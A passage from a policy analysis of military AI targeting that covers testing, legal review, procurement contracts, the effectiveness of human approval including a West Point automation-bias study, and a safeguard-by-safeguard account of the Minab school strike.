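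Armed groups sometimes misuse protective emblems to hide fighters. Whenever the system detects an emblem but other signs look hostile, it is safer for it to stop and refer the case to a person than to discount the emblem. Discounting it would reduce the one clear mark of protection to another input in a score.

### Repeat the tests when something changes

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. That assumption can fail in a different country or season, or when an enemy has noticed what the system looks for.

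If a detector recognises fighters by their pickup trucks, fighters who find out can switch to bakery vans. The old test results still hold for pickups, but the detector now misses the fighters. When the force retrains it on vans, it begins to flag bakers. Because enemies who adapt this way imitate civilians, each round of retraining can bring the target profile closer to ordinary civilian behaviour. Any rise in the error rate would fall on the people whom the fighters copied, and even 120,000 error-free trials of the previous version would not reveal it.

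Goussac and Boulanin write that in Ukraine an advantage gained from AI can disappear within months as the other side develops countermeasures. A very large test could take longer than that, so a force at war might do better with a smaller one that it can repeat often. This test would combine a fixed set of hard cases with a fresh sample from the past few weeks. The supplier shouldn't see the fixed set, or its engineers may tune the model to those cases.

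Updates create the same need. Some suppliers now sell AI as a service and update it continuously, usually through the cloud, so the model a force uses in June may differ from the one it tested in March. An assessor should ask for the version number in the test report and the one in use. If they differ, someone needs to explain what changed and who repeated the tests.

### Legal review under Article 36

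Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states that are party to it to review any new weapon or way of fighting they study, develop, buy or adopt. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The lawyers doing this review depend on the earlier steps. Without error rates, they can hardly judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also need a description of the weapon's normal use to judge that use.

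Goussac and Boulanin call effective reviews a potent safeguard, but they also say the duty to conduct them is narrow. It binds only parties to the Protocol, which include neither the United States nor Israel, though a state can carry out reviews under its own policy. The Protocol also does not define "new" or "weapon, means or method of warfare", so the duty may not cover some military AI.

Loitering munitions and other autonomous weapons clearly need a legal review. A narrow reading of that requirement would exempt decision-support systems because they don't fire anything. The exempt systems would include software that ranks people or buildings for attack, language models that draft target lists, and tools that estimate how many civilians are near a target. They would also include detectors that put boxes around vehicles on an analyst's screen, even though the same detector would be reviewed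 if it were part of a munition.

There is a good argument for a broader reading. Routinely choosing whom to bomb from a scored list looks like a method of warfare, and the software is an essential part of it. A scoring system can affect who dies at least as much as the choice of bomb does. The objection is that armies use software everywhere, and lawyers who had to review every map and database would have less time for dangerous systems. A state could meet this objection by reviewing only software that nominates targets, checks them or estimates civilian harm.

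Sari and Evans explain that the law of armed conflict governs the use of AI whether or not the system is a weapon. A system that falls outside Article 36 review must therefore still be used lawfully, but the article does not require anyone to check it in advance.

A one-time review also works poorly for a system that gets updated. Lawyers and engineers can agree beforehand which changes will require another review, such as a new category of target, a new region, a retrained model or a lower cut-off. Few states publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how often a review has stopped or changed a system.

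### Put the checks in the contract

A force that demands all these checks may still have no right to the data they require. Many military AI systems are proprietary, and the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon can obtain what it needs to test them and monitor their performance. A force should secure that access before signing the contract, because the contract settles what the supplier must deliver and prove.

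Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols. Applied to a targeting system, a contract could require the supplier to:

- give independent testers access to the model and to records of its training data
- report errors by group, place and condition
- announce every update in time for the force to repeat the tests
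- provide the documents that a legal review needs
- fix or withdraw a system that the force cannot use lawfully

A 2022 Pentagon plan for responsible AI already called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the Pentagon applies such guidance when it compresses its timelines, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. Goussac and Boulanin's study draws on policy documents, interviews and a workshop, and it doesn't measure whether better contracts lead to fewer errors. The contract terms are useful mainly because the other checks are difficult without them.

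A different weakness in Britain is that its main directive on dependable military AI devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and only three to law, by Sari and Evans's count. The law of armed conflict does not require companies to ensure that their products comply with it, so a company may spend years on a system that the armed forces cannot lawfully use. The ministry must then choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. Britain is also piloting the AI Model Arena, which compares models against the ministry's own benchmarks. This could help buyers check sellers' claims, but a standard benchmark can't replace a test on data from the place where the system will be used.

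The main argument against strict terms is that they slow down purchases. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products, and the government has said it does not plan to regulate AI in defence. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, though few details are public. A country fighting for its survival has strong reasons to accept a drone that works most of the time. But buying quickly can also cause military problems. According to the Brennan Center, autonomous drones that US start-ups sent to Ukraine were error-prone and easy to jam.

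### The Pentagon's shrinking test office

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees tests of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, and it reports to both the head of the Pentagon and Congress. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires realistic operational testing.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop all work that the law did not require. He called this work redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Adding up the unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, shows that the office was back up to 45 posts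 in January 2026.

The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Part of this drop does not reflect a loss of scrutiny, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes. In other cases, the office decided that a programme no longer needed oversight.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Part of this evidence comes from the staff themselves, who have an interest in a larger office. The figures for fast-track programmes are stronger evidence. GAO found that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). GAO also reported concerns that the armed services might be using fast-track routes to avoid operational testing.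 These concerns are relevant to AI because armed forces want to buy it quickly.

The office has also removed all its public reports from its website (Air Force Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Those annual reports were one of the few places where outsiders could read about a weapon's failures in testing.

In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for improving test policy, including bringing in testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds, which would suit software that changes often. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one. According to the letter, the Pentagon had not acted on any of them by August 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that a separate office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only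 three of its ten posts by February 2026.

These numbers measure the capacity to find faults and don't show that a faulty targeting system has reached troops. A legislator can ask whether Maven is one of the 173 programmes, and who has tested the current version besides Palantir and the system's military users.

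## Whether human approval catches errors

Even a carefully tested system will pick some wrong targets, and armed forces rely on people to catch them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The legal scholar Dorsey (2025) writes in *Proportionality under Pressure* that many people regard errors in decision-support software as minor because they presume that human oversight will correct them. Assurances like Cooper's rest on the same presumption, for which there is little public evidence.

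### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role by its relation to "the loop", the process that leads to an attack. When a person is in the loop, the system waits for approval before it attacks. A person on the loop watches the system and can stop it, but it attacks if they do nothing. When people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. An assessor who is unsure which description fits can ask what happens if the operator does not respond.

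A promise of "human supervision" may mean only that a person is "on the loop", able to override the weapon but not required to approve each attack. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* quotes a definition of autonomous weapons that includes "operator-supervised" ones, which select and attack targets by themselves unless an operator overrides them. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one at the Pentagon can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

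*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) points out that decision-support systems have a person in the loop by definition. But that person may control only the last of many decisions. Suppose software searches 50,000 buildings, proposes 200 as targets and estimates how many civilians are in each. An officer who approves ten of them is in the loop for those ten attacks, but the software selected the buildings the officer reviewed and supplied the civilian estimates.

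### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should adopt it. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters usually mean that a person understands the situation well enough to judge an attack and can actually prevent it.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, since a commander might exercise that judgment hours earlier by deciding where to switch a weapon on and for how long. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought it possible to have a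 human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

The American wording sensibly leaves room for cases such as a ship under missile attack, where the crew has seconds to respond and could die if someone had to approve every shot. The weakness is that the military itself decides what is appropriate. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from an advocacy group, objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Because the directive is about weapons, it also may not cover software that only proposes targets.

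"Meaningful" is vague too, but it directs attention to whether the person makes any difference to the outcome. A force can test that.

### What a person needs in order to refuse

Human approval protects civilians only if the person giving it can find a reason to refuse and is able to act on it. That requires time, independent information, knowledge of how the system fails, and the authority to refuse.

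Review time is the easiest factor to check. Lavender's reviewers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name, which would leave almost no time to catch errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If they are right, an assessor should examine the commanders' rules more closely than the time spent on each name.

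Independent information has to establish both whether this kind of person or object is a lawful target and whether the thing about to be hit is the one that somebody approved. Wolf's example is the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, bombed during the Kosovo war. The attackers mistook the embassy for a different building, so even a faultless legal opinion on the intended target would not have prevented the strike. Wolf adds that established procedures usually need only one of these checks for a given target. Software that first classifies a man from his records and then looks for him needs both.

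An officer's authority to refuse depends on orders and on what happens to officers who do refuse. Abraham's sources said they had to treat Lavender's selections much like orders. An officer who obeys such a rule isn't showing automation bias, and training in critical thinking won't help. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, blaming the organisation when its procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An assessor can ask how many nominations each reviewer rejected last month, and why. If no reviewer rejected any, the approval was a formality unless every nomination was correct.

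Finally, reviewers need to know where the system goes wrong. Someone who has read that a detector confuses people with bushes in heavy rain can check its detections more carefully in that weather. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, recommends better technical literacy for commanders and enough time to verify targets. She explains that facial recognition returns only a probability, never a definite yes or no. If the screen shows just the word "match", the reviewer can't see that the result is uncertain.

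### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues provide some of the only experimental evidence on how future officers handle machine advice. In May 2025, they studied 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They could go by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured.

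In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. In the remaining rounds, they received no advice. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and was right or wrong at random. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing.

The researchers measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. They reported the results in two ways that are easy to confuse.

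| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI-advice trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials only (adjusted prediction) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the first row are lower because the advice was correct in about half of those trials, so following it could not cause an error. The second row shows how often wrong advice changed someone's answer, adjusted for age, sex, practice results, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap.

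Cadets did not necessarily catch the other 92 per cent of errors. If a cadet had already misidentified the aircraft and then received the same wrong answer as advice, the final answer was wrong, but the trial did not count as automation bias because the cadet had not switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

By a rough estimate, about 31 per cent of the AI's wrong recommendations ended in a wrong identification. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of the practice rounds. If their first answers were equally good in the easier rounds, they started out wrong in about 59 of the roughly 258 trials with wrong AI advice, and they switched to a wrong answer in another 20. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the cadets had practised by then but were also under time pressure.

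### A doubtful figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice when it is right, was much more common than automation bias, but their own counts cast doubt on this conclusion.

The paper reports keeping only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its count of 516 is very close to what we would expect without that filter. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, for a total of 1,180 trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials. Keeping only the contradictions would have left about half as many.

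The 516 trials therefore almost certainly include some in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. Because the researchers define following advice as switching to it, a cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it seems to count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, so this would explain about 199 of the 229 supposed rejections. The remaining 30 or so would be only slightly more than the 20 cases of automation bias. The 45 per cent is therefore not a reliable measure of how often people distrust good advice.

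### How far the results carry over to targeting

The comparison suggests that cadets resist wrong advice better than other people their age, but it doesn't establish why. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may help. Yet neither participants' knowledge of AI nor their practice results significantly predicted their errors. The public also took the test three years earlier, before chatbots were common. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap hardly matters because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but people's readiness to believe a machine may have changed in those years.

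Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public barely reacted to that description. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the adviser was no more likely to be right when it was described that way. Trusting a good test record is sensible when the record is true, but an exaggerated one could mislead the officers who pay attention to it.

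The stakes were low, since cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course points, nobody could die, and no superior was pressing for more targets. The AI was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a force would accept. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. A reviewer who checks 24 targets in a shift meets two or three errors if 10 per cent of the list is wrong. If 1 per cent is wrong, he meets one error about every four shifts, and may have stopped looking for errors by then.

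The experiment's greatest limitation for judging adversarial framing is that participants could give only two answers. Every aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, and none was an airliner, so the experiment can't show whether an officer would notice a civilian whom the system had labelled an enemy.

### The USS Vincennes

In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

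The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter jet. Because they expected an enemy, crew members misread the ship's data, which showed the plane climbing, and reported that it was descending towards them.

People can therefore adopt an adversarial frame even when the system they are using does not have one. Requiring human approval would not have saved the passengers, because a human did approve the shot. Someone assigned to look for evidence that the plane was civilian might have saved them.

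One disaster is weak evidence of how often people wrongly overrule machines, and nobody keeps a count of the false alarms that officers rightly distrusted. But the case is a reason not to assume that the person is safer than the software.

### How many people careful review would take

Anyone can calculate whether a force has enough staff to carry out the careful review it promises. If it examines 1,000 targets a day and spends 30 minutes on each, it needs 500 person-hours a day. On 12-hour shifts, that is about 42 people, with 21 on duty at any moment.

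| Review time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | People on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 |

These are minimum figures, because reviewers need breaks during a 12-hour shift. If each person reviews files for eight hours per shift, meeting the 30-minute standard takes 63 people.

US forces hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That rate doesn't show how quickly the targets were reviewed, because analysts can examine a fixed site months before a war, and the force then has to confirm only that nothing has changed. An assessor should ask when each target had its last full check and how long the final check before the strike took.

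In the Army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000. If all 20 did nothing but review, they would have a little over 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, but they also have other work, so the real figure would be lower. Adding 42 reviewers would use only a small part of the staff savings. Cooper wrote that AI can reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds. A force can use the time it saves to check targets or to attack more of them.

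More review time means that the same number of operators can process fewer targets. Wolf explains that the law takes this into account by requiring only "feasible" checks, which lawyers usually take to mean those that are practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. A unit under fire can plausibly say that half an hour per target is not feasible, but a wealthy force that planned its campaign in advance would have more trouble arguing that it was not feasible to find 42 analysts.

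ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the problem is worst when decisions must be made quickly or communications are broken. Autonomy is most useful in those conditions because the machine can act alone, but operators also rely on it most heavily then.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine and the September hearing

The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. It became public in June through internal documents seen by Bloomberg, according to Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Amoussou writes that the revision opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. The new doctrine reportedly foresees systems that initiate action under human control.

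*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, interprets this as a move from approving each strike to monitoring strikes that AI initiates, with perhaps only seconds for a veto, which would put the commander on the loop. But "initiate action" could also mean that software sends a drone to take a closer look, or starts preparing a strike that a person must still approve. The Pentagon has not released the text, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right. Cooper's statement that humans make the final decisions would fit the second reading but be hard to reconcile with the first.

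Congress may not know either. Early in the war with Iran, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said lawmakers lacked the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he told NOTUS (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*), adding that he was not looking for it. A legislator who wants to know could ask how the doctrine is worded and what happens when the commander does not respond.

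*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This was probably the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and an institute for innovative governance. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier. Their warning is consistent with the arithmetic of review time, but a hearing of this kind can't establish how often US reviewers miss errors, a figure the Pentagon would have to supply.

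### What might make approval work better

One proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This makes them look at the evidence and leaves a record of how often they changed their minds after seeing its answer. Participants in the West Point experiment did this and still sometimes switched to wrong answers. The experiment cannot show how much the method helps, because no participants saw the advice first. The method would also be hard to apply in Maven, where the yellow box is already on the video when the analyst looks, so reviewers would need a version of the footage without the boxes.

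A second reviewer could also catch errors, but how many depends on how independent they are of the first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the first reviewer stops 60 of them. An equally good second reviewer who works from different evidence would stop 24 of the remaining 40, leaving 16. One who sees the same screen, with a colleague's approval already on it, might stop only four, leaving 36. Either way, the second review takes another 500 hours. These numbers are only an illustration, because the West Point experiment did not include second reviewers.

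A bipartisan bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Requiring independent evidence addresses the right weakness, but someone will have to define "non-AI source". If one model picks out a house from drone video and another translates an intercepted call about it, the call may look like independent confirmation even though it also depends on AI. The time limit is also questionable, because after five years of mostly good advice, reviewers may be less alert than they were at the start.

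Training probably helps, but the evidence doesn't show which kind. The cadets' results are consistent with military education making people more careful. AI knowledge had no measurable effect, which suggests that a lecture on machine learning won't be enough. Practice on the system's actual mistakes seems more promising. It could also keep people who rely on the system from losing the ability to judge without it as quickly, a risk Just Security warns about.

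On-screen explanations are a less certain remedy. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the best designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Some of the most useful changes come before human review. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, including the choice of whom to count as a target, which method to use and which features to rely on. If better features cut the wrong nominations from 100 to 30, a reviewer who misses 40 per cent of errors lets through 12 instead of 40. Wolf acknowledges that stricter standards have a military disadvantage, because more real targets will escape detection.

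A force can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in an exercise. Testers could add 50 civilian cases to a list of 1,000 nominations, keep the usual deadlines and screen, and count how many of the planted cases reviewers approve. They should also count the genuine targets that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would score perfectly on the planted cases. Running the exercise with 30 minutes per target, and then with five, would show how much accuracy the force loses when it speeds up.

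## The Minab school strike, followed through each safeguard

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US reviewers had a primary school in the town of Minab on their list of military targets. This was a real error of the kind that such an exercise would plant. Nobody removed the school from the list, and missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

An outdated record caused the strike on the school. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and the official US database still listed it as part of the base. There is no public evidence that software mistook the pupils for fighters.

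### The strike and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in Hormozgan province, in southern Iran, beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Staff were already sending the children home because the war had begun, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths. Many parents said the attack came half an hour or less after the first notice.

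A UN fact-finding mission of independent experts on Iran concluded that US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school twice, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026). An Iranian education official counted three hits. Weapons specialists identified the missile type, and no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks. A video located by the investigative group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk diving into the naval compound next door, so it doesn't by itself prove what hit the school.

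The school building was probably targeted rather than hit by a stray missile. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck it and 12 structures in the compound. The UN mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. Planners had evidently treated it as part of the base.

Early death counts were higher than later ones. In March, Iranian officials reported 168 dead children, according to Reuters (2026), while Human Rights Watch (2026) cited the Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175 dead. In April the county prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars looked for independent sources for each name, and by October it listed at least 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or under.

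President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. On 19 May Admiral Cooper testified that the strike "correlated" with a US attack, but in September the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The building stopped being part of the base between 2013 and 2016. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists the changes: a new fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, blue and pink walls, and the removal of the watchtowers. The school also had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon with military intelligence, kept labelling the building as military, and Central Command officers used its data to create the strike coordinates.

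In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The note never reached the commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times after it had been listed, but nobody updated the entry.

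The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 GAO warned of long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The age of the pictures may matter less than whether reviewers had a reason to look for a school in them. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the fence and entrances had appeared. A satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article summarising a Bloomberg investigation. If these dates are right, the old pictures probably showed a school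 too.

### Maven on the first day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven combined the intelligence, matched targets with weapons and suggested attack routes, as Klare describes.

How the school got onto that day's list is less clear. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a report for the news site Semafor, says a military compound would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list that the US has compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts could be true if Maven proposed an existing database entry for the opening attack, passing on a false record it had not created.

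The United States chose the pace. According to Erfan's summary, an order for an extensive assault left staff far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. But the school had been there for about a decade, so analysts could have checked it long before the order. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Postponing a strike on a doubtful building by a few days would have done little harm unless the building posed an immediate threat.

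### Five chances to stop the strike

| Safeguard | Did it exist? | Did anyone use it? | What it had to pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data upkeep | Yes, mostly by hand | An analyst noted the change, but nobody corrected the official entry | The building was no longer part of the base |
| Software warning | Change detection existed, but apparently only on request | Unclear | The entry conflicted with newer information |
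| Verification | Yes, but one check was optional | Central Command reviewed its targets, but how closely is unclear | The playground, or the age of the evidence |
| Civilian-harm review | Barely, after staff cuts | Reportedly not for this site | Children were in the building on school mornings |
| Command approval | Yes | Probably | Nobody had confirmed what the building was now |

Data upkeep came closest to working, because the analyst had seen what mattered. Linking the two systems would have helped only if the note had also put the target on hold until someone resolved it. An expiry date might also have failed if it was based on the entry's last review, because the repeated reviews would have made the entry look current. The expiry date has to depend on when someone last collected evidence about the building's use.

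The user and the supplier seem to have had different expectations about software warnings. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag the stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir's position is reasonable if its contract covered only software that displays and combines the military's data. But if staff relied on Maven to check the records and Palantir had never agreed to do so, each side left the check to the other.

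The military had computer vision software that could compare satellite images pixel by pixel. According to Albergotti, human reviewers commonly checked each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and requested such a comparison if they saw an anomaly. Whether anyone requested one for Minab is unknown. This order of work wastes the software's main advantage, its ability to detect changes, because a person has to notice something odd first. Running it on every fixed target would produce more false alarms, but planners had years to deal with them.

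Verification also included "target vetting", an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people for it.

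An outside source would have been the most useful check, because reviewers who all start from the same DIA label can repeat the same error. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps. An enemy could exploit this by labelling a barracks as a school online, so a mismatch should hold the strike until an analyst reviews the case, not remove the target automatically.

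According to Erfan's summary, no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, and cuts had left Central Command with one such official instead of ten. At half an hour per target, one person working 12 hours a day would need about 42 days to review 1,000 targets. The reviewer could have started with buildings that were near homes or had several public entrances, which would have included the school.

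The commander was the last person who could refuse the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who had no reported part in the operation, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if Petraeus is right, the commander may have seen only a naval building with few or no civilians expected inside. Just Security points out that a lawyer reviewing the same outdated data would not have found the error either. A commander can't personally inspect 1,000 buildings, but he can order his staff to hold back any fixed target that lacks recent evidence of how it is used.

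There might have been another chance after the first missile. An injured teacher said the second hit less than a minute later, which would realistically leave no time for a new decision. But a Red Crescent doctor said staff moved pupils to the prayer room and the principal phoned parents before the second explosion, which suggests a longer gap. Launch and flight records should show how long the gap was and whether anyone could still have diverted the missile.

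### People, software or both

Three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either not found public information about the school or not entered it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can.

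In September, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review gave a different emphasis, telling Bloomberg that the causes included overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. O'Connor reports in Newsweek that several media accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The 2019 note may not count as an ignored warning, because nobody in command seems to have received it.

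The two groups of officials mostly explain different things. Albergotti's sources explain how a school came to be listed as a naval building, a mistake that people almost certainly made. Bloomberg's sources also explain why nobody caught it, and Maven may have mattered here because it shortened the work and gave staff false confidence. The September account probably deserves more weight on this point because its sources took part in the review, but they too were anonymous, and outsiders can't compare what they said with the report.

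Albergotti's claim that AI would have avoided the error is plausible for a system someone has told to search for schools, but it doesn't describe the system the US was using. A language model can search business listings in seconds, but only if a developer or an officer gives it that task and access to the listings.

Just Security suggests that if Maven used old DIA codes without checking them, it may have "laundered" an existing error by giving it an air of analytical confidence. Amnesty International (2026) argues that AI magnifies the risk of relying on outdated data. This risk exists even if the software works correctly. Suppose that one target record in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building as military, and reviewers catch none of these errors. A force that strikes 100 targets per campaign would hit such a building in about one campaign in five. A force that strikes 1,000 would hit two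 on average, and one that strikes 13,000 would hit 26. Faster targeting also leaves less time to examine each record, so reviewers could miss a larger share of errors.

Errors of this kind are older than AI. Before the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it reportedly relied on an outdated map. Removing Maven would not have corrected the database, and a slower force could still have struck the school. Maven's logs would show whether it recommended the building, what date and label it displayed, and how long each reviewer had the file open. These records would reveal much more about AI's role than another statement that a human made the decision.

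### How far adversarial framing explains the silence

The word "naval" may have shaped every later question staff asked about the building. Once they accepted it, they had to decide how important the target was and which missile to send, and nobody had a clear duty to look for signs of a school. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He also said that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them.

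The law's presumption in favour of schools gave little protection here because the definite label left reviewers little reason for doubt. If reviewers looked at an image that showed a playground and still saw a base, their expectations probably affected what they saw, as happened with the crew of the *Vincennes*. But a reviewer who had only seconds, or never opened the image, could have missed the playground without any bias against Iranians.

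The missing database link is also poor evidence of adversarial framing. A note reporting that a former school now held missiles would apparently have had no effect either. To show that framing affected the database, investigators would have to find that changes from military to civilian use were recorded more slowly than changes from civilian to military use. The DIA could measure this with a sample of buildings that had changed use in each direction, but no such comparison is public.

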